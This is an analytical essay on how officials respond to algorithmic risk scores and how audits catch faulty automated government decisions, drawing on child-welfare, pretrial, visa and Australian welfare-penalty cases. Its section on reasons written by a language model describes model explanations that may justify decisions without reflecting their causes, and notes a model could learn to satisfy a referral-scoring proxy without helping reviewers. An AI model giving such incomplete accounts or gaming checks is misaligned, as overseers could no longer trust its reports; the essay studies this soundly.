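Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other information contradicts it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides the resulting mistakes into omission errors, in which someone misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, and commission errors, in which someone acts on a false flag. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people abandon a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is still more accurate than they are.

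In the research that De-Arteaga and her colleagues review, complicated tasks and time pressure make people rely too much on automation, while having to account for their decisions makes them rely on it less. Much of the work on automation bias comes from cockpits, medical diagnosis and industrial control, where a person could in principle find the right answer. Algorithm aversion appears mostly in forecasts of what people will do. Many government risk scores are forecasts, so results from cockpits may be a poor guide to how officials use them.

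*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from a person. This alone doesn't show automation bias, since it makes sense to follow advice that is usually good. A test for bias needs to give people other evidence that contradicts the advice, and to compare how they respond when the same advice comes from a human.

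In two Dutch experiments on the assessment of teachers, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other information about the teacher. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. In the second experiment they also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern called *selective adherence*. The pattern was about as strong for the human expert's advice as for the algorithm's, so the algorithm gave participants a chance to act on a prejudice they already had.

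These results suggest that an agency's overall override rate can mislead by hiding differences between groups, though they don't establish how serving officials behave. If officials correct 30 percent of the wrong low scores in one group and 10 percent in another group of the same size, the agency will report that they correct 20 percent.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) summarises an experiment in which 340 judges gave simulated sentences. Seeing a risk score made them more likely to send a poor defendant to prison and less likely to send a richer one. In real courts in Maryland, where people had made errors in calculating the recommended sentences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low for violent offences and to discount those that were mistakenly high, according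 to De-Arteaga and her colleagues.

### How a score changes the weight given to risk

A score can also alter a decision without misleading anyone about the risk. A judge who considers releasing a defendant before trial has to weigh the chance of a missed court date or a new arrest against the defendant's liberty. The score estimates only that chance. Green and Chen tested its supporters' usual assumption that it improves the judge's estimate of the risk without changing how the judge weighs that risk against liberty.

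They built two models, one for pretrial release and one for government home-improvement loans, from records of about 47,000 defendants and 45,000 borrowers. Both were about as accurate as similar tools in research and practice. In May 2020 the researchers recruited people in the United States through an online marketplace for small jobs, and 2,140 passed the checks. Each participant dealt with either defendants or loan applicants, in one of four conditions:

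- estimate each person's risk without seeing the model's score
- estimate each person's risk after seeing the score
- decide whether to release the defendant or approve the loan without the score
- make the same decision with the score

The researchers kept estimates and decisions separate because asking someone to estimate a risk would itself draw attention to it. They then used the average estimate for each defendant or applicant to represent the risk that the deciding participants perceived, and fitted a model that in simplified notation is

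$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,r + c\,S + d\,r\,S$$

$p$ is the probability that a participant detains the defendant or refuses the loan, $r$ is the perceived risk, and $S$ is 1 if the participant saw the score and 0 otherwise. If the score affects only people's estimates of risk, $c$ and $d$ should both be zero. A positive $c$ means that people who see a score are more cautious at every level of risk. A positive $d$ means that they react more strongly to increases in risk.

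When a score was shown, the loan participants became more cautious at every level of perceived risk. For example, with the invented values $a$ = −2, $b$ = 4, $c$ = 0.4 and $d$ = 0, an applicant whose risk participants perceive as 30 percent in both cases has a 31 percent chance of refusal without a score and a 40 percent chance with one. In the pretrial setting, participants shown a score reacted more strongly to increases in risk.

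Green and Chen then simulated what would have happened if the scores had improved people's estimates without changing how they weighed them. Compared with that simulation, the change in weighing reduced government aid by 8.3 percent in the loan setting and increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 percent in the pretrial setting. Government Technology, a trade publication, reports that participants didn't seem to realise that their thinking had changed.

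Of these findings, the loan result is closest to the problem of a proxy that omits part of the goal. Governments lend to poor homeowners partly because banks won't, so a lender who considers only the risk of default will refuse the people the scheme is meant to help. Even an accurate score can cause this, because it measures only one of the scheme's goals and officials see no number for the other.

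The participants were not officials, and a judge with 20 years of habits might be harder to influence. Green and Chen reply that judges and financial professionals share many of the biases seen in lay people. Another weakness is that participants who estimated risks could earn up to a dollar extra for accuracy, while those who made decisions could not, so the two groups may have given the score different amounts of attention. If so, some of the apparent change in how people weighed risk could be a change in how much risk they perceived.

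### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The best evidence that officials can catch a faulty score comes from a computer error in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call screeners at the county's hotline for suspected child abuse and neglect decide which reports to investigate, and since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20. One model estimates how likely each child is to be removed from home, and another estimates how likely someone is to call about the child again. The screener sees the highest score for any child in the report. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the program labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

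For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the program calculated some scores from false inputs. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga and her colleagues later calculated the scores the program should have shown and compared them with what screeners did up to the end of 2017. Their analysis covers 11,802 reports from before and after the launch, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate.

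Screeners did use the tool. The county still investigated about 45 percent of reports, presumably because it lacked the staff to investigate more, but the selection changed. Among reports that should have carried the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58 percent before the launch to 71 percent after it.

Screeners didn't follow the displayed score blindly, though. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low and around 30 percent of the others. They investigated reports that should have had the mandatory label at about the same rate however low the displayed score was. Among the investigated reports with displayed scores between 11 and 15, social workers who visited the families opened a case in more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. Because the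 social workers had been to the home, their decisions were more independent than the recalculated score, but they still came from the same child-welfare system.

Screeners were worse at catching scores that were too high than scores that were too low. The researchers found a clear effect only among the highest scores, where screeners investigated 66 percent of all reports labelled mandatory and 57 percent of those labelled mandatory by mistake. Some of the families in the mislabelled reports may have warranted a visit anyway.

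The screeners' working conditions probably explain much of their success:

- they had heard or read the details of the call, which the score didn't take into account
- they could look up the county's records, where the correct figures were still available
- they had learned to make these decisions before there was a score
- they could disregard the score, although the highest ones required a supervisor's agreement

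The researchers couldn't test which of these mattered most. They wonder whether screeners who start the job with the score on the screen will ever learn to read the raw records as well. They also note that the display gave no reasons for a score. Showing the inputs might have exposed the false zeros, or it might have given screeners a neat summary they trusted instead of the records.

The glitch gave the model wrong inputs but left its target variables unchanged, so screeners could find the error by comparing the score with information they already had. A badly chosen target would be much harder to find this way. The model's targets, removals and repeat calls, depend on who reports a family and what officials decide as well as on the child's safety. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) criticises such tools for taking a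 narrow idea of risk from administrative data and drawing attention away from the circumstances that families and caseworkers deal with. If the county's records overstate the danger in some families, a screener who matched the corrected score perfectly would overstate it too.

### Percentages that nobody discussed

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) records how officials talk about scores. It draws on transcripts of 41 pre-pandemic meetings in which caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, decided whether to investigate 207 reports of child maltreatment. As part of a larger trial, the county randomly assigned teams to work with or without a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be removed from home within two years. Teams with the score were supposed to reach a preliminary decision before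 looking at it.

The screen also showed what share of children with each score were likely to be removed from home. It was under 5 percent for scores below 9 and 35 percent for a score of 20, so about two-thirds of the children with the highest possible score would probably stay at home. In the transcripts, caseworkers discussed only the score out of 20. They found the middle of the scale useless, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number". Nobody used the percentages for their main potential purpose, which was to help decide how much risk justified an investigation.

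When a score agreed with the team's decision, caseworkers accepted it. When it didn't, they usually explained it away. They were right that the score couldn't reflect a recent divorce or an injury described in the new report, because the model used only historical records. But they also mistakenly expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, when the model contained no criminal-justice data on parents. The county had given them three hours of training, and some admitted that they hadn't read the materials.

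Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision, and no significant association between scores and decisions. The study has no independent measure of which children were in danger, so it is equally possible that the caseworkers resisted automation bias or that they dismissed useful warnings. Asking them to decide first may have protected their judgment and also made them reluctant to revise it. They also knew that researchers were recording them.

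Officials can also ignore a tool that has a better target. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot of a tool that recommended the employment programme with the best estimated effect for each jobseeker, rather than ranking jobseekers by risk. The organisers gave caseworkers access to the tool at random, and the caseworkers largely ignored its recommendations.

Changing what the screen shows might help, but the evidence comes mostly from people using other kinds of software. Studies reviewed by De-Arteaga and her colleagues suggest that people rely more on a system when they have seen it perform well or when its makers report high accuracy. Very complicated explanations make a system seem less accurate, and some explanations mislead people. In a study of Facebook's news feed, explanations helped users understand how the system worked but didn't help them judge whether its output was correct.

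The same limit would apply in a public office. An explanation such as "the score is high because of four earlier reports" lets a caseworker check whether there were four, but not whether removal from home was the right outcome to predict. Plainer wording would at least make clear what the number refers to. Instead of "risk score 20", the screen could show that about 35 in 100 children with this score are likely to be removed from home within two years, and that the estimate doesn't use the new report. Since the Douglas County caseworkers ignored percentages already shown to them, the county would need to test whether anyone reads the longer version.

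### Green's case against relying on oversight

Many laws and guidelines allow governments to use an algorithm as long as a person makes or reviews the final decision. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 such policies and argues that they have two flaws. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably do the oversight the policies require. Second, by assuming that this oversight works, the policies make it easier to adopt systems that should have been rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the result.

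The second flaw is the more serious one if the proxy is wrong. An agency that knows its tool leaves out an important need might fix the tool, or it might write into the procedure that staff should use their judgment. Changing the procedure costs less and sounds responsible. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, pointed to human checks when it defended its AI-assisted review of contracts. But Green's claim is partly about politics, and it is hard to prove because nobody can observe how many of these systems a government would have refused to buy if it couldn't have promised human review.

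In Allegheny County, experienced screeners with good information and real discretion reduced the harm from faulty scores, whereas full automation would have let every wrong score through. De-Arteaga and her colleagues conclude that agencies should design systems to help people find mistakes. This is still compatible with much of Green's argument, since he doesn't want governments to remove people and let the algorithm decide. He wants an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable at all, with evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and to publish this for public review and approval before using the system. Allegheny County could provide some of that evidence now, but not before it launched the tool.

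Green's proposal has drawbacks. An agency that is good at writing justifications may get a weak system approved. Public review also takes time, which could delay a system that is better than the office's existing habits. That delay is easier to defend for decisions such as removing a child from their home than for sorting routine letters.

Language models may make oversight harder, because they can choose and summarise the evidence that an official sees. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, compares this with imperial China, where emperors kept the right to decide while ministers controlled which documents reached them. An official who receives a polished draft can approve it more quickly than they can reconstruct the file. The mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Niu compares countries between 2016 and 2024 and finds that those with more capable and more digital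 governments have fewer publicly recorded AI failures. He reads this as consistent with failures becoming less visible, but the pattern would be much the same if capable governments made fewer mistakes.

None of these studies tests whether officials can recognise a wrong proxy. The Dutch participants and the Allegheny screeners faced doubtful or wrong predictions. Green and Chen's participants had a reasonable prediction of one goal among several, and in Douglas County nobody knew which scores were misleading. An agency could run the missing test fairly cheaply by giving 600 assessors the same set of past home-care cases, each with a correct prediction of the recorded band. In half of the cases, independent clinicians would have found the band's budget too small because it ignored a particular need, and the file would mention that need. One group would see only the band, another "92% likely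 to belong in band 3", and the last the percentage with a sentence on what the band leaves out.

If the second group raised fewer of the inadequate budgets than the first, the confidence display would be making the divergence harder to notice. If the third group raised more of them without raising the adequate budgets, the extra sentence would be worth adding. If the third group raised both kinds equally, the sentence would only have made assessors more generous, and the agency would do better to change the bands.

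## What audit trails and audits can detect

An agency can also check decisions after they are made. A *process audit* checks whether a decision followed the stated rules, while an *outcome audit* uses an independent measure to check whether it achieved its purpose. An auditor can do most of a process audit from stored records, but an outcome audit requires finding out how the person affected fared afterwards.

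### What a decision log holds

Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, recommends an audit trail that users can't alter and that includes:

- who created or changed each document, and when
- what they changed
- each key decision point, with the law or policy behind it
- every element of any calculation
- who made the final decision, and under what authority
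- changes to the program and to the legislation it applies

A log like this helps applicants as well as auditors. If a man asks why his home-care budget is so low, staff can find the assessment answer that lowered it, such as "can climb stairs", and correct it if it is wrong.

However, the guide also recommends deriving the audit trail from the program's business rules, the written instructions that programmers turn into code. A need that no rule mentions then leaves no entry in the trail. Suppose a woman with dementia needs someone in the house at night, and the questionnaire doesn't ask about nights. Her log can correctly record every answer she gave, the version of the formula, her budget and the assessor's name. An auditor who recalculates her budget will get the same amount and approve the decision.

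A log can accurately name a department head as the decision-maker even if that person never saw the file. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025), which advises officials on drafting Australian bills, says that a law authorising automated decisions must name a person, by position or title, who is ultimately responsible. The law usually treats the computer's decision as that person's own, so applicants and courts know whom to hold responsible.

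### A thousand home-care decisions

Suppose an agency sets 1,000 home-care budgets. A process audit recalculates all of them and finds that the program computed 990 correctly. Independent clinicians then visit 200 of the applicants, chosen at random, and judge that 20 have too little money to meet their needs. The estimated rate of underfunding and its 95 percent margin of error are

$$\hat{p} = \frac{20}{200} = 0.10, \qquad 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{200}} \approx 0.04$$

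The underfunding rate is therefore about 10 percent, give or take 4 points, or 60 to 140 of the 1,000 people. Both audits can be right, because only ten budgets were miscalculated and a random fifth of the cases would contain about two of them. Most of the 20 underfunded people probably received the amount the rule specified.

Complaints can't replace the sample, just as requests for review couldn't supply an error rate in aged care. If ten underfunded people complain, there may be only ten such people, or 100 if one in ten speaks up. The agency can't know what share of underfunded people complain until it has measured underfunding in some other way. Complaints are still useful because they arrive early and may describe a need that nobody thought to ask about.

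The clinicians' judgments are also imperfect. If they caught every underfunded person but wrongly judged 5 percent of the others to be underfunded, the true rate would be about 5 percent, half the estimate. Estimates for small groups are also imprecise. If the sample includes 20 people from remote areas and four of them are underfunded, the estimate for remote areas is 20 percent, with a margin of roughly 18 points either way. An agency worried about remote areas would have to sample more people there.

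An audit can select cases at random and still not measure outcomes. Britain's yearly sample of Universal Credit claims, for example, measures only payment errors, so a claim can pass even if the household can't live on the correct amount.

### Unlawful cancellations that passed the checks

A larger sample won't help if the auditor compares decisions with the wrong rules. This happened with Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, a largely automated system that penalises people on unemployment benefits for failures such as missed appointments. People who repeatedly fail to meet requirements enter a "Penalty Zone", where a third penalty cancels their payment. They must then wait four weeks and apply again.

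The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) traces the error to a one-word change in the law. Until April 2022, the law said that officials "must" reduce or cancel the payment of someone who persistently failed to meet requirements and had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials also had to consider whether the penalty was appropriate, for instance when someone missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day. The computer system was not changed. When an official recorded a failure without a reasonable excuse, it still cancelled the payment at once, without anyone considering whether that was appropriate.

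The agencies made 985 unlawful cancellations this way between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, affecting 964 people, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). First Nations people made up 46 percent of those affected, compared with 16 percent of the employment service's users over most of that period. The cancellation step may not have caused this difference, since people had to collect several demerits before they reached it.

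Two agencies could have noticed the error. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations was responsible for the policy and the computer system, and Services Australia made the payments. The department had intended the amendment to match existing practice. Its policy staff assumed its lawyers understood the automation, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the new wording. In April 2021 Services Australia asked what removing "must" would mean and said a meeting about its questions was "critically important". After that meeting, the department wrote that it understood the amendment would not affect Services Australia's work. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found no record that Services Australia raised the matter again.

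Both agencies had quality checks. The department tested whether the software matched its business rules, but those rules were out of date. Services Australia had a system for catching decisions that the legislation didn't support, but its staff believed the automatic cancellations were lawful, so they were unlikely to flag one. Under that assumption, checking all 985 decisions would have been no more informative than checking ten, but a lawyer could have found the problem by comparing one file with the amended law.

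Nobody noticed the error for about 17 months after the change. In September 2023, outside lawyers raised it while advising the department on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice and received a draft in March 2024. The Ombudsman thought the draft gave the department enough reason to act, but the department did not pause the cancellations until July, nearly ten months after the lawyers had raised the issue.

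The Ombudsman's guide recommends recording beside each business rule the section of the law it comes from. When Parliament amends a section, staff can then look up every rule that depends on it. They still have to understand the amendment, because if the people who write the test cases believe nothing has changed, the old program will pass their tests.

Even if an official had considered each person's circumstances, as the law required, they might still have cancelled some of the payments that were cancelled unlawfully. By 1 December 2025 the department had recommended immediate compensation for 651 of the 964 people, but this doesn't establish how many would have kept their payments. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found the compensation process unfair, partly because people had to track down old information to support further claims.

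The problem may also be much larger. The Ombudsman's second report mentions concerns about cancellations under another section of the same law, and cites a headline in which *The Guardian* put the number of people affected by illegal cancellations at more than 300,000. The Ombudsman didn't test that figure in either of his two investigations.

An outside review by the consulting firm Deloitte found wider faults in the system. According to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), Deloitte compared the system with operational policy, business rules and IT. It concluded that it couldn't give assurance about the system's decisions, and that the system's logic didn't match the policy or the intent of the law. This process audit was much better than the agencies' own. To learn whether the penalties help people find work, somebody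 would have to compare the later employment of people who faced them with that of similar people who didn't. The pause in cancellations might allow such a comparison, although it applied to everybody at once.

### When checking displaces performance

Critics of auditing have long argued that it can shift attention from performance to procedures that are easy to check. An organisation that expects an audit writes more procedures and keeps tidier records, because auditors examine those. The records then become a proxy for good work, and staff have a reason to improve them whether or not the work gets better.

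In Australia, private employment providers make many of the early decisions that can lead to a penalty, and the department rates their performance. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended that the department stop giving "moderate" ratings on criteria for which it had too little data, and publish "not assessed" instead. A full set of ratings looks like evidence of supervision, but officials were overturning a high proportion of providers' decisions, and the department's action against providers didn't seem to reflect this.

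The argument fits the unlawful cancellations less well. The agencies' checks failed because they used an outdated standard, and checking procedure more strictly against the law would have exposed the error. There is also no evidence that the agencies would have measured outcomes if they had spent less on quality assurance. In the home-care example, the process audit also found ten wrong budgets that the agency could correct the same day.

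### A visa that the department wouldn't check

Sometimes the person affected supplies the evidence that an automated result is wrong, and officials don't look at it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes the case of Mr D, a foreign citizen who lived in Australia with his family. He had applied for protection and held a bridging visa, which let him stay in the meantime. The Department of Home Affairs refused his application, but he appealed and one division of a tribunal sent the case back for a new decision.

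Three months later, a second division of the tribunal dealt with his wife's application. It stated that it had no jurisdiction over Mr D's application because the first division had already decided it. Department staff recorded the lack of jurisdiction but not the reason. In October 2023 the computer system treated the entry as showing that he hadn't made a lawful appeal, and cancelled his visa.

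Mr D's lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision. The department told Mr D to apply for another visa, then rejected his application on the false ground that he had no valid protection claim still open. It rejected his next application because nobody had revoked the cancellation. It also told him that it couldn't review a decision once made, and that he shouldn't keep complaining. His third application succeeded. By then his employer had suspended him over the visa, and his family had gone more than two months without income.

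A process audit of the cancellation could easily have missed the error. The recorded input was true but incomplete, the program applied a real regulation to it, and the result followed. The missing reason was in a document that Home Affairs already had but didn't check. In Allegheny County, by contrast, call screeners corrected faulty scores partly because they could look up the original records and did so.

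The Ombudsman's report doesn't establish why. Staff may have trusted the computer too much (automation bias), or believed they had no power to reopen a decision. Training might help with automation bias, but only a change in procedure would help if staff thought they lacked the power. The department accepted all six of the Ombudsman's recommendations, including a review of its safeguards for automated decisions and of how it records tribunal decisions.

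One case can't show how often this happens. The department could find out by searching for every visa that the system cancelled after a "no jurisdiction" entry and reading the tribunal's reasons in each case. That search is possible only if the department's records show why each visa ended.

### The missing Robodebt records

To undo Robodebt, Services Australia had to work out which debts relied on income averaging, which the government had accepted was not a legal basis for a debt. Its system did not reliably mark these debts, so staff went through the debts by hand, according to ZDNET's summary of a report by the Ombudsman.

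The search was slow, and people kept paying while it went on. The agency stopped collecting a debt only after staff had identified it as averaged, so for some months it pursued many debts that it knew probably had no legal basis. The Ombudsman said the agency should have paused collection of all debts from the programme. Services Australia replied that this wasn't technically feasible, because its system couldn't separate these debts from others that the same person owed.

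The number of debts due for refund also remained uncertain. The government first expected to refund about 470,000 debts, worth A$721 million, and the count later rose to 507,000. KPMG, an accounting firm the agency hired to check the process, reported that the agency accepted a high risk of missing some debts.

One extra field recording the calculation method whenever the program created a debt would have prevented much of this. Staff could have listed the averaged debts within days and frozen them. The field wouldn't have shown that averaging was unlawful, but once lawyers had identified the fault, it would have made the people affected much easier to find. The employment department was better placed after the unlawful cancellations because it could review every cancellation made under the section in question.

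### Reasons written by a language model

When a system applies a fixed rule, its log can record the steps of the calculation. A large language model can write a reason for each decision, but that reason is more text generated by the same model. It may be a plausible justification that leaves out what led to the decision.

In the review of American humanities grants, for example, ChatGPT had to answer yes or no before it gave a reason. A language model writes its text in order, and each word depends on the words before it. Unless the model had worked through the question beforehand, it had already given its answer when it wrote the reason, so the reason recorded in the spreadsheet could explain the answer without having influenced it.

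If a system has to write its reasons before its decision, the reasons can affect the decision, but they may still be incomplete. A researcher can check this by changing the order of the facts, much as in the tests of automated marking. If the decision changes and the written reasons never mention the order, the log omits a cause of the decision.

de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026), in *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, ran part of this test. The researchers, who work at the Spanish bank Santander, gave a language model 300 invented banking cases and a written policy, and asked it to approve, decline or refer each case, among other options. When they reversed the order of the information and softened the wording about risk, the model changed its decision in a third of the cases. They didn't check whether its reasons mentioned the order or the wording, so the result shows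 that presentation matters but not how often the reasons conceal it.

The main concern was cases that the model referred to a person for review. A useful referral names the missing information and explains what would settle the case. By one measure, 27 percent of the model's referrals looked compliant but omitted too much of this to be useful. That estimate is very imprecise, since its reported spread of 14 points implies a sample of only about ten referrals.

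The researchers then had fixed rules decide the clear-cut cases before the model saw them, and added further checks on the model's work. The share of empty referrals fell to 7 percent. But the rules produced referrals from templates, which scored perfectly by design. Of the referrals the model still wrote, about 41 percent were empty. The overall share fell because the model made fewer decisions, and its explanations did not improve. The scoring method is also a proxy, because it searches the text for case details and explanatory phrases. A model could learn to include these without helping a reviewer.

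The study used one fairly old model, Llama 3.1 70B, and no real customers, so these rates may not apply to a benefits office. An agency can run the stronger test on its own system. It could take 300 past applications, change only the order of the facts, and count how many decisions change and how many of the stated reasons mention the order. It should also store the exact instructions, input and model version with each reason so that an auditor can rerun a disputed case, because a reason stored without them is much weaker evidence.

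### What Australian rules require

Most of the Australian rules and proposals concern records, lawful procedure and human responsibility. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide covers all three, and advises agencies to test a system against the legislation each time they modify it and to keep monitoring its decisions. It lists "client outcomes" among the things agencies could consider monitoring, which is the closest it comes to recommending an outcome audit. But its checklist isn't mandatory, and agencies can follow most of it without finding out whether the people they serve are any better off.

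Parliament did create a binding duty for employment services. The 2022 law that changed "must" to "may" also required the head of the employment department to issue a Digital Protections Framework. The framework has to cover natural justice, human rights, transparency and freedom from bias, privacy, and accessibility. More than three years later, the department still hadn't issued one. It had deferred the work after the Robodebt inquiry to wait for government-wide rules. The Commonwealth Ombudsman didn't accept this as a reason to leave people unprotected. According to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Assuring the integrity of the Targeted Compliance Framework*, the department consulted the public on a draft in September 2026 and is considering the responses.

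The framework could make some errors easier to catch. According to the Ombudsman, it requires reasonable steps to assure quality in the design of automated processes, and it requires decisions to be reasonably transparent to the people affected. But none of the five subjects that Parliament listed requires the department to measure whether its services or penalties get people into work.

The department is restarting the penalties in stages. Duggan, the head of the department, said in an August 2026 statement, *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, that two of the paused powers would resume on 26 October if they passed testing. On 19 October the department announced that it would resume some of them. The power behind the 985 unlawful cancellations remains paused, probably until early 2027. The government has promised human involvement in key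 parts of these decisions, and discretion where the law requires it. This should correct the legal fault if officials really consider each case, which an auditor could check by reading a sample of their written reasons.

Broader rules are still at the proposal stage. The OAIC, the national privacy and information regulator, suggested in *AGD consultation paper use of automated decision making by government* that the government consider requiring agencies to record what information goes into an automated system and where it came from. A record of the source might have led staff to the tribunal's full decision in Mr D's case. The OAIC also suggested a central register to monitor systems in use and any adverse consequences. *Automated Decision-Making in Government* (Chaney, 2026), a policy paper by a member of parliament that does not represent government policy, goes further and calls for a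 mandatory legal framework with controls on individual decisions and independent oversight.

External auditors can examine questions that an agency hasn't asked itself, but they have to choose among many programmes. The ANAO, the national audit office, lists the aged-care assessment system only as something it could audit. The proposed audit would cover the system's implementation and delivery. About 113,000 people were waiting for an assessment at the time, for an average of 53.5 days. An audit of those delays would be valuable, but it could find that every assessment happened on time without showing whether the budgets were enough.
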